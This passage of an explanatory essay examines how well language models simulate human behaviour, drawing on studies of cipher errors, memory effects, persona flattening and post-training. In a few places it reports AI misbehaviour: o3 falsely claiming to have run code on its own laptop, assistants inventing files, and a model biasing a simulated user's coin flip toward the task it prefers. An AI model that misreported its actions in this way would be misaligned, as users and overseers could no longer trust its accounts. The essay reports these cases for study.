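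Models that learn from the output of earlier models can lose whatever is rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of writers have some habit, and that a model learns from a sample of 100 texts. The chance that none of the 100 shows the habit is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. Once a model has lost the habit, later models can't learn it from that model's output. Real training sets are much larger, but they also contain much rarer habits. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of loss when each generation of models learned mainly from the previous one's output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding machine-written text to the original human text, rather than replacing it, avoided the collapse. Old human text is therefore likely to stay valuable, although it can't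 teach a model how people have changed since it was written.

### Averages without individuals

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's ratings of some qualities, such as how pleasant things are, resembled individual people's ratings more closely than those people's ratings resembled one another. A model can achieve this by leaving out individual variation. Suppose that each person's ratings combine a part that everyone shares with an independent part of their own. If two people's ratings correlate at r, the shared part alone correlates with each person's ratings at √r. With r at 0.64, a model that gave only the shared part would correlate with each person at 0.8, which is higher than the correlation between any two people.

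A model can match a group's average answer without matching how much people in the group vary. Suppose that people rate a policy from 1 to 7. Half of the young people give it 3 and half give it 5, while half of the old people give it 4 and half give it 6. The averages are 4 and 5, and the standard deviation within each group is 1. A model that answers 4 for every young person and 5 for every old person gets both averages right, but its standard deviation within each group is 0, and the groups no longer overlap. If we pick one young and one old person at random, the young person rates the policy higher a quarter of the time among real people, but never in the model's answers.

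The training text contains this variation, since all these people could have written about the policy, but it usually doesn't say who they were. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) argues that this omission has a second effect. Writers seldom state their race or gender, so text that names a group is often about the group and written by someone outside it. A model asked to speak as a member may then repeat what outsiders think members would say. The study tested four models against 3,200 people, covering 16 demographic identities, and found that the models' portrayals leaned towards outsiders' versions of a group and varied less than its members did.

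Personality labels have the same weakness, because few people describe themselves as narcissists. Wubuli and colleagues (2026), in the journal *Ethics & Behavior*, compared 404 people in China with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, according to *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality* in the newsletter Beautiful Minds. (The newsletter's author helped to create one of the study's questionnaires.) The people answered questionnaires about four "dark" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism) and about "light" traits such as faith in humanity. The researchers told the models to play people with these traits. The people and the models then judged moral dilemmas, and the researchers measured separately how much the judgments depended on consequences, on moral norms and on a general preference for doing nothing.

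People with darker traits paid less attention to moral norms, and Machiavellianism and sadism accounted for this effect. People with more faith in humanity were more willing to act. The models got the direction right, with dark characters caring less about norms and light characters caring more. But the dark characters' sensitivity to norms was close to zero, lower than real people's. All four kinds of dark character gave nearly the same answers, as did the different kinds of light character, even though the researchers had explained to the models how the traits differ.

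The comparison is less fair to the models than it looks. The models were acting out a label, while the people answered as themselves, and someone who scores high on narcissism is usually ordinary in most other ways. A reader of the newsletter compared the models' answers to those of people who exaggerate their faults on a personality test, which some tests include scales to detect. A fairer comparison would ask people to judge the dilemmas as they imagine a Machiavellian would. If their answers were as extreme and as alike as the models' answers, the models would have copied something human, the popular idea of a bad person.

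Other studies suggest that the models' grasp of these traits isn't entirely crude. *When AI "possesses" personality* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 could play good and evil characters at different levels, and that the level affected their moral judgments. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026), models given further training on one dark trait scored highest on that trait. Their scores on the other dark traits rose too, but some increase is expected because these traits also tend to go together in people. If training can separate traits that a prompt can't, the models may have learned more about the differences than they show when a prompt only names a trait.

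Describing a person in more detail doesn't reliably help a model answer like them. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) reports that written personas rarely make vision-language models, which take images and text, answer like the people described, and giving models details about the participants in Psych-201 didn't help either. A model has little room to store details about individual writers, so it has to infer from the description how such a person would answer. That requires text that includes both people's circumstances and their choices, and most writing includes only one.

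## Errors that come from the network and not from people

Some of the mismatch between models and people comes from gaps in the text, and some comes from the network that learned from it. Dearnaley makes this point by calling a language model a simulation of people but not an emulation. A console emulator reproduces how the console's chips work, so old games run on it with their original glitches. A programmer who rebuilds a game by watching people play it may make it look the same, but will add new bugs. Pretraining is more like the rebuilding because it compares the model's words with people's words, but not the steps that produced them.

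On this view, a model should reproduce human errors when it simulates people successfully, and make errors unlike a person's when the simulation fails, because a different mechanism produces them. Dearnaley offered this as an argument rather than a finding, but it is a reason to look for the second kind of error in tasks where a habit that helps predict text leads to a wrong answer.

### Likely answers and unlikely ones

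Autoregression means predicting each word from the ones before it. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system trained to do this should favour likely text even where likelihood is irrelevant. One of the paper's tests used rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding, whether or not the decoded text makes sense.

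GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the messages when the answers were ordinary sentences from a news service, and 13 per cent when they were strings like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

Another message decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer, given the coded message, is proportional to

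p(message | answer) × p(answer)

If a network had learned the cipher perfectly, the first term would be zero for every answer but the right one, and the second wouldn't matter. Suppose instead (the numbers are invented) that it gives the message a probability of 0.9 if the answer is "owl" and 0.01 if it is "own". Suppose also that after "a bridge of their", it gives "own" a probability of 0.5 and "owl" one of 0.00001. The products are 0.005 for "own" and 0.000009 for "owl", so "own" comes out about 550 times more probable, even though the first term is 90 times larger for "owl". With rot-10, a version that people rarely use, GPT-4 sometimes gave an answer unrelated to the message. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as "To be or not to be".

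GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. It sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. Ascending and descending order are mentioned with similar frequency, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well both ways (82 and 80 per cent). Ignorance of spelling doesn't explain the cipher errors, since GPT-4 could spell 99.9 per cent of 1,000 test words. It was also poor at judging which questions were hard for it. After each of fifteen wrong answers, the researchers asked it to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 10, and it answered 1 every time.

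McCoy and colleagues didn't give these tasks to people, which they acknowledge limits their claims. They suspect that people show most of the same effects more mildly. People might even replace "owl" with "own", because readers often take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter got the candle. Human codebreakers also guess likely words. So the model's errors may lean in the same direction as people's, but they seem larger than a person's would be in a task where the model has the rule and only needs to apply it.

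Some weaknesses that seem mechanical also appear in people. Models often fail when someone rewords a question slightly. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on everyday questions about cause and effect, and found that small changes often led to errors in both groups, and that the errors were similar. People averaged 71 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 reached 90 and GPT-5.2 reached 87, but their responses matched the human ones less closely.

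### Models that reason before answering

The journal version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found the same kinds of effect. None of these models had the long training in step-by-step reasoning that later models received. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, which did have that training.

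o1 was much better, particularly at rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9 per cent of the time, where GPT-4 had managed 3 per cent. But its accuracy on ciphers still ran from 92 per cent for the likeliest answers to 47 per cent for the least likely, and it spent more tokens thinking about the unlikely ones. Rare tasks could also still cause trouble. When every word in a list began with "i", which made sorting harder, o1 again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

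Nobody seems to have published the same tests on models from 2026. Two studies from 2025 suggest that the bias persisted in models newer than those McCoy and colleagues first tested. *CipherBank* (2025) tested models on nine kinds of cipher. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58 per cent and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 averaged 18 per cent. Models generally did better when the hidden text was familiar, such as a line of Shakespeare. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o correctly decoded each letter of the nonsense word "rakibo" but then gave its answer as "ranker".

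Current models are far more capable, and many can write and run a short program that decodes a cipher without regard to likelihood. They may rarely make this mistake in practice, but they could still have the bias, because using a program avoids it without necessarily removing it.

### Remembering the first and last items

People soon forget the wording of a long email but may remember the gist for years. A model has the exact wording until the conversation ends and then keeps nothing, unless the developers have given it a way to save notes.

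Human and model memory can look alike. People who hear a list of words recall the first and last ones best, patterns called the primacy and recency effects. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) describes a similar U-shaped curve in language models, which used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long input. This was surprising because the transformer, the usual design for a language model, can in principle retrieve any token in its context equally well. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) tested Pythia models on lists of 20 facts. All the models showed primacy, but only some showed recency, and the full curve appeared only in models that were large enough.

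The usual explanation in people is that they rehearse the first words most and still have the last ones in mind when they begin to recall. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found different causes in Mamba, a design that carries forward a running summary instead of looking back at earlier tokens. In simplified form,

new summary = a × old summary + new token

where a is less than 1. If a is 0.9, a token's contribution shrinks to 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent, after 20 steps, so recent tokens count for more. The advantage for early items came from particular channels in the network, and disrupting those channels reduced it.

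Mamba's recency effect loosely resembles human forgetting, since its summary of earlier text fades. Its primacy effect comes from the channels and not from rehearsal, and transformers can produce the same curve without a fading summary. The training text may also contribute, because writers tend to put important things first and last. Training the same network on text without that habit would show how much of the curve comes from it.

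People who remember one item from a list tend to remember its neighbours next. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) relates this pattern to induction heads, the attention heads that copy earlier text. These heads could produce a similar order of recall in a language model by matching tokens, even if the brain uses a different mechanism.

### When characters know too much

Two people in a conversation have separate brains, but when a model writes a conversation, one network produces both sides and can use all the text so far for each word it writes.

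In the online forum essay *The Bleeding Mind*, Adele Lopez argues that a language model's characters leak into one another. In her example, Alice decides to bake a cake, Bob feels privately guilty about the omelette he had that morning, and Alice opens the fridge. Alice should expect eggs until she sees that there are none, but a model can predict her reaction without tracking what she believes. Writers leave out most irrelevant details, so the omelette probably matters to the story, most obviously because it used up the eggs. Bob's private thought then directly affects what Alice says.

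The shortcut gives the right answer in this scene. A wrong answer would be Alice complaining about the missing eggs before she opens the fridge. An experimenter could test for the leak by deleting Bob's thought and checking whether that complaint becomes less likely.

Lopez thinks assistants have a version of the same problem. A model trained mostly on conversations in which the assistant succeeds without a false start learns to assume that it knows what the user wants and has everything the task requires. It may invent a file it needs, or assume that a web project uses React, a popular programming toolkit. A reader objected that an assistant is supposed to see the whole conversation, so there is nothing to leak. Lopez replied that the network guesses what the user wants, and the assistant treats this guess as the user's actual intention. She acknowledges that developers now train models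 to admit what they don't know.

The essay relies more on intuition than on experiments. People also overestimate how much others know. The omelette shortcut comes partly from how people write, and someone who had learned about life only from stories might use it too.

Marks and colleagues describe a leak that is easier to measure. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between two tasks, answering a question about dice or writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. When the model completed the user's message, it made the coin land on the side that led to the dice question 88 per cent of the time, and on the other side 1 per cent of the time. The bias appeared across many combinations of tasks that the Assistant likes and dislikes. The base model typically gave each side about 50 per cent, so post-training had caused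 the Assistant's preferences to affect what the model wrote as the user.

### Situations no writer has faced

A model may run as thousands of copies at once, or be paused halfway through a sentence and resumed a week later. None of the writers it learned from has experienced either, so even a perfect copy of them would not determine how the model behaves in these situations.

The model has to extrapolate from something else. If a user asks it what being paused is like, it could draw on accounts of sleep, which are mostly calm, on what people write about dying, or on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that pleads with the astronaut disconnecting it. These sources lead to very different answers, and a small cue in the prompt may determine which one the model gives.

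A model that extrapolates from people can make false claims about itself. Marks and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have made a mistake copying a number by hand. They also point out that stories seldom show a character who is comfortable with being switched off, works alongside copies of itself or lives without lasting memory, and they recommend adding such characters to the training data. Some examples will accumulate anyway, as newer models learn from text by and about older ones.

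### A human-like character, badly simulated

Marks and colleagues accept that assistants make mistakes people wouldn't. Models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the r's in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself.

They compare these mistakes to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have meant the character to be wrong, may not have known the right temperature, or may be using the number for something outside the story, such as a coded message to readers. They think only the coded message would count against the persona selection model. They think the strange mistakes mostly happen because the network is portraying a human-like character and isn't good enough at it.

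This matches Dearnaley's account of where the errors come from and conflicts with the view that they reveal an alien mind behind the character. But calling the network "not good enough" can explain away any un-human behaviour after the fact, unless somebody separately checks what the network can do.

The most informative mistakes are those a network makes even when it can do better. Haiku 4.5 could clearly add three and five, yet it answered "no" to a simple yes-or-no question about the sum. Marks and colleagues suggest that it had learned two conflicting things about the Assistant: that it is knowledgeable, and that it says no to such questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. One could test this by having the same network answer as a schoolteacher in a story. If the "no" disappears, the mistake came from what the network learned about the Assistant. If every character says "no",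 including those who have just done the sum correctly, the mistake comes from the network itself.

The coin-flip experiment comes close to such a test. The base model could write the user's line without favouring either side, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation for the post-trained model's bias. Training on the Assistant's lines may also have changed how the model writes the user's, so the bias needn't come from a hidden goal. Miscounted letters should become rarer as models improve, but greater ability alone wouldn't necessarily remove this kind of bias.

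## How training after pretraining changes the copy

As the coin-flip experiment showed, post-training can make a model worse at writing as somebody else. The largest comparison of base and post-trained models so far suggests that post-training also makes models slightly worse at predicting what people do. Some other experiments find the opposite, mostly because they test a different kind of prediction.

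### Scoring models on people's responses

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) presents Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what they saw and how they responded. In one experiment, people pressed E if a string of letters was an English word and R if it wasn't. The person in the paper's example correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk" but also pressed R for "seaplane".

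The researchers scored each model by giving it the transcript up to each response and recording the probability it assigned to what the person did next. The score is the average penalty, calculated from these probabilities as in pretraining, so lower is better. If a person wrongly answered that "seaplane" is not a word, a model that gave nearly all its probability to the correct answer gets a heavy penalty. The researchers tested the models only on people whose transcripts they had set aside for testing, up to 100 from each dataset.

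They tested three families of open models: Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3. In almost every comparison, the post-trained model predicted people less well than the base model it came from. The average difference (Cohen's d) was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training, which rewards correct answers reached step by step, and 0.07 for training models to process images. The base model Qwen2.5-72B predicted people best.

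By the usual conventions these effects are very small, since even 0.2 counts as small. If we picked one response at random from each model's results, the post-trained model would have the higher penalty about 53 per cent of the time at a d of 0.11, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. (This assumes that the penalties follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true.)

But d divides the difference by the spread of the penalties, which is large because some responses are much easier to predict than others. In an earlier study by many of the same researchers, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model further on people's choices and called the result Centaur. The average penalty fell from 0.58 to 0.44, a d of 0.20. These penalties are in natural logarithms, so the typical probability the model gave to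 a person's choice rose from 56 to 64 per cent.

With the same spread, a d of 0.11 would mean a difference of about 0.08 in the penalty, which makes each response about 7 per cent less probable under the post-trained model. A whole session of 100 responses would be about 2,000 times less probable. The effect is too small to notice in a single answer but large enough to matter to a researcher choosing a model to simulate an experiment.

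The gap between base and instruction-tuned models also widened with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the wider gap means that post-training cancels more of the gains from better pretraining, but the newest assistants don't necessarily predict people worse than older ones did.

### Overconfidence and missing details

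Post-trained models tend to give more predictable answers than base models, which could lower their scores even if they had lost no knowledge of people. Suppose that 70 per cent of people choose the first of two options. A post-trained model that gives that option a probability of 95 per cent will have a higher average penalty than a base model that gives it 70 per cent. But both models rate the first option as more likely, so the option each rates higher matches the person's choice 70 per cent of the time. If overconfidence were the whole problem, post-trained models should do at least as well as base models when we count only these matches. Binz and colleagues found that they did worse on this measure too, so post-training must also change which response a model rates as most likely.

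The prompt format doesn't explain the result either. Post-trained models normally receive text marked up as a conversation, and the main tests left out these markings. When the researchers added them, the models predicted people even less well, especially in the Qwen3 family.

Researchers who want a model to behave like a particular person often describe that person in the prompt. Binz and colleagues tried this by placing a short interview before each transcript, covering the person's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores where available. The effect on fit was negligible (d between −0.02 and 0.02), even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

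This may be because the transcript already contains better information. After someone has made 50 risky choices, knowing their age does little to help predict the next one. Another possible reason is that the model fails to connect a description with behaviour, as the digital twins did on new questions. Scoring only the first few responses in each session would help separate these explanations, because the model would have little of the transcript to use. If the interview still made no difference, the model may be failing to use the details, or the details may be weak predictors of what one person does.

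### Why SimBench favours post-trained models

On SimBench, instruction-tuned models with more than about 10 billion parameters generally beat their base versions. This result differs from the Psych-201 result partly because the tasks differ. In Psych-201 a model predicts one person's next response, while in SimBench it predicts how a group divides between the options.

The two studies also obtain the predictions differently. SimBench takes a base model's prediction from the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, but asks instruction-tuned models to write down percentages. A model could give the first option a probability of 97 per cent when it answers a question itself, yet write that 70 per cent of people would choose it. When Hu and colleagues scored instruction-tuned models by their answer probabilities, every model they tried did much worse, and many fell far below the score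 for predicting an even split. So SimBench also shows that post-training makes a model's own answers a worse guide to people's. It adds that a large post-trained model can still describe people well when asked to.

The effect of post-training also depends on how much people disagree. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and measured disagreement with normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly across the options. Where people largely agreed, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a question with two options. On the most divisive questions, tuning made the predictions worse. The correlation between entropy and the benefit of tuning was −0.942, but this is for averages over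 groups of questions, and single questions vary much more.

Post-training would produce this pattern if it concentrates probability on a favoured answer, which helps when nearly everyone gives that answer and hurts when they don't. Hu and colleagues estimated that tuning lowered scores by 1.74 points by narrowing the models' predictions and raised them by 6.46 points in other ways, for a net gain of 4.72. They think the gain probably comes from better instruction-following. But only the tuned models were asked for percentages in the benchmark, so some of the 6.46 points may come from the method of asking rather than the tuning.

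### Choices that depend on what happened before

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, removed this difference by scoring both kinds of model on their answer probabilities. They matched 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers and tested them on 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. For example, in the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value every round, and the person accepts or refuses each offer.

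The researchers then ran similar tests on games that people play only once and on choices between lotteries, such as a 60 per cent chance of $10 or an 80 per cent chance of $7. In each pair, the winner was the model whose probabilities correlated better with people's choices. The table shows the number of wins, excluding pairs in which a model rarely gave a usable answer or neither model predicted people's choices well.

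| Choices predicted | Wins for base models | Wins for post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion (deciding whether to trust a seller) | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation over a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
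| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the multi-round games, but post-trained models won when there was no history. The reversal within the bargaining game is particularly useful evidence because the rules and the people are the same in every round. The first-round differences in persuasion and negotiation could be chance. Many of the models are closely related, so the 235 comparisons are weaker evidence than 235 independent ones would be, but the base models' advantage in the multi-round games appeared in all 23 model families.

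Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models predict how people should act rather than how they do. For the games played once, they compared the models' predictions with the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. People's choices correlated with it at 0.62, the post-trained models' predictions at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28. When people play for several rounds, they also retaliate, return favours and bluff. Post-training may make models underestimate this behaviour, because people who rate a model's replies are unlikely to approve of much of it.

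A simpler explanation is that base models are better at continuing a pattern. If a person has refused three offers, a model trained only to continue documents may predict a fourth refusal without representing retaliation. Shapira and colleagues list the use of history among the possible causes they haven't separated. They tried prompts without the dialogue, but too few pairs of models gave usable answers.

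Whichever explanation is right, history helps explain why Psych-201 and SimBench disagree. Psych-201 consists of whole sessions, in which most responses follow many others by the same person, while every SimBench question stands alone. History may also explain why post-training did more harm in some Psych-201 subjects than in others. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, the average d was 0.18 in experiments on language, 0.12 in reasoning and 0.06 in economic games. Psych-201 includes both repeated games and games played once, so opposite effects may partly cancel in the figure for economic games.

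### Errors that disappeared

If post-training favours correct answers, it should remove human errors that lead to wrong ones. The best-known evidence comes from early OpenAI models. For *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote 150 new puzzles in the style of the bat-and-ball problem and gave them to 455 people and ten models. One puzzle asks when a cave is half full if a colony of bats doubles in size every day and takes 60 days to fill it. The correct answer is 59 days, but the tempting answer is 30.

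| Who answered | Correct | Tempting but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| People | 38% | 55% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models gave the tempting wrong answer less than 5 per cent of the time, because they mostly failed to understand the puzzle. Larger models understood it well enough to make the mistake, and the largest GPT-3 models made it more often than people did. The error nearly vanished in the chat models. The same happened with trick questions that need no arithmetic, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah).

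The chat models usually wrote out their working, which would help anyone avoid the tempting wrong answer. But when the researchers told ChatGPT-4 to give only a short answer, it was still right 88 per cent of the time and gave the tempting answer only 10 per cent of the time. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that the chat models had developed better intuitions from earlier exposure to similar problems. In support, they report that GPT-3-davinci-003's accuracy on puzzles of the bat-and-ball type rose from zero to 78 per cent when they put 30 solved examples before each puzzle.

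These results don't isolate the effect of post-training. GPT-3-davinci-003 had already gone through some post-training, and OpenAI published too little about the chat models for outsiders to know what else had changed. The experiment shows only that a human-like error can appear as models grow and then disappear in their successors.

### Biases that grew stronger

Other human biases are stronger in post-trained models than in people. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than harm caused by doing nothing. They gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to 285 people chosen to represent the US population.

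The models recommended doing nothing more often than people did. They were also more altruistic in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. A second experiment with 490 people confirmed this stronger omission bias and found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias people didn't share. Cheung and colleagues point out that rewording the question could therefore reverse a model's advice even when the action stayed the same. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more everyday situations.

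Such results are sensitive to the wording of the test. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's judgment, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views don't hold up. The preference for "no" is a bias of this kind. Omission bias is harder to attribute to wording, because it reappeared in an experiment that tested wording separately.

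A formula that Shapira and colleagues use to explain their own results shows how the same training could remove one human habit and strengthen another. Developers often use a form of reinforcement learning that rewards good replies but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. The best solution to this problem gives a reply x the probability

π\*(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x) / β)

where π₀(x) is its probability before reinforcement learning, r(x) is its reward, and β sets how strongly the training discourages change.

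The same training can nearly remove a human error and strengthen a human bias. Suppose β is 0.2 and a model initially gives the tempting answer to a puzzle 80 per cent of the time and the correct one 20 per cent. If only the correct answer earns a reward of 1, its odds rise by a factor of exp(1/0.2), or about 148, and the model then gives it 97 per cent of the time. Now suppose the model initially recommends doing nothing in 60 per cent of moral dilemmas, and raters slightly prefer this recommendation because it sounds cautious. If it earns 0.2 more reward than the alternative, its odds rise by a factor of exp(0.2/0.2), or about 2.7, and the model then recommends doing nothing 80 per cent of the time.

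Under the formula, two replies that earn the same reward keep the same relative odds, so human habits should survive wherever they don't affect the reward. Real training only approximates this solution, and teaching a model one thing often changes its behaviour elsewhere, as the experiments on insecure code showed. The examples also assume that raters favour caution. This is plausible, but the comparison with people doesn't test it.

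### Training a model to predict people

Centaur shows that further training can also make a model more human-like. Its developers added 0.15 per cent more parameters to Llama 3.1 70B and trained these new parameters on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The training penalty applied only to predictions of people's responses, not to predictions of the instructions.

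Centaur predicted new participants better than the original Llama in every experiment, and better than the specialised models psychologists had built for particular tasks in all but one. The improvement carried over to experiments it hadn't been trained on. Psych-101 included a learning task about spaceships looking for treasure, and when Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a version about magic carpets, its penalty was 0.51, against 0.63 for the original Llama. On logical reasoning, which they had held out of the training data, its penalty was 1.65, against 1.92 for Llama.

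Centaur could also behave like people when it played whole experiments by itself. In a game of choosing between two slot machines, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In another experiment, participants had to predict the choices of either people or an artificial player. Centaur predicted people's choices correctly 64 per cent of the time, but the artificial player's only 35 per cent of the time. Human participants had also struggled to predict the artificial player.

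In 2026, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the tasks in Psych-201 that weren't in its training data. It predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, with an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Even the low end would mean that post-training doesn't have to make a model less human-like, and that the outcome depends on what the training rewards.

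The improvement was smaller on SimBench, where Centaur scored 8.54, against 1.21 for the Llama base model and 16.56 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Hu and colleagues found that Centaur improved because it kept the base model's ability to represent divided opinion, while instruction tuning raised scores on questions where people agree. Nobody has yet combined the two advantages in one model.

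Critics object that Centaur predicts human choices without modelling the processes that produce them. It may have high fidelity to individuals and populations but little process fidelity. This is a serious objection because training rewards only accurate probabilities, however the model produces them. A person might keep choosing the left-hand slot machine because they remember its payouts, while a network might predict the same choices from the fact that they rarely switch. The network's predictions would fail only if an experimenter changed the payouts halfway through the session and the person switched machines in response.

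The evidence on Centaur also includes response times. The more evenly Centaur divided its probability between the options, the longer people took to respond, and this link was stronger than for the original Llama or the specialised models. But a question that divides people can also be slow to answer for reasons unrelated to how Centaur works. The successful transfer to magic carpets is evidence against simple memorisation, though it doesn't show that the network learns about the carpets the way people do. Psychologists can still use such a model to find regularities that their theories miss, and then look for the process behind them.

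### Whether reinforcement learning will leave a human-like persona

Marks and colleagues left open whether personas would still explain an assistant's behaviour after heavy reinforcement learning. One argument that they would rests on how little information rewards carry. A reward for whether a program passed its tests carries at most 1 bit, and less if one outcome was more likely than the other, so 10 million attempts would supply at most 10 million bits. A network with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits at the rate that Morris and colleagues measured, nearly 3,000 times as many. On this view, reinforcement learning can't build a psychology from scratch and has to work with the characters that the network learned in pretraining.

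This argument is sound, but it only limits how much the rewards can specify, not how different the resulting behaviour can be. Picking one character out of a million takes only 20 bits, and that character could be very unlike an ordinary person. Learning can also draw on more than the final score. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned go without human games, by playing against itself, and became stronger than the version that had learned from them. Each game had a single result, but the program also searched through possible moves and trained on what it found. Language models mostly lack a comparable search, though developers may find ways to add one.

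The opposite view is that developers will use so much reinforcement learning that the human-like persona becomes unrecognisable. This could happen because, in the formula for the best solution, the reward counts for more and the starting point for less as β shrinks. In the puzzle example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the factor in favour of the correct answer from 148 to about 22,000. A model trained this hard to finish long tasks would probably lose human habits that get in the way, such as giving up or getting bored. By the same formula, its sense of humour should survive if no task depends on it.

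Psych-201 gives some reason to doubt that such neutral habits survive further training. Training models to handle images made them slightly worse at predicting people's behaviour, although recognising pictures doesn't obviously reward less human answers. The image models may have received other post-training too, but if they didn't, some of the decline is a side effect. Such side effects could add up over a long training run, even if no reward targeted these habits.

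So far, the persona is easy to recognise. Reasoning training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, reduced fit only slightly more than instruction tuning did, and the persuasion techniques that work on people still work on reasoning models. The argument from information therefore better describes the models tested to date. The widening gap in the Qwen family suggests this may change, but it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because pretraining and the other parts of post-training also changed between generations.

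Better evidence would come from saving copies of one model at intervals during a long run of reinforcement learning and scoring each copy on human habits that affect the reward and habits that don't. If only the habits that affect the reward faded, most of the persona should survive even very heavy training. If both kinds faded together, the loss would be a side effect of the training itself, and more training would increase it.
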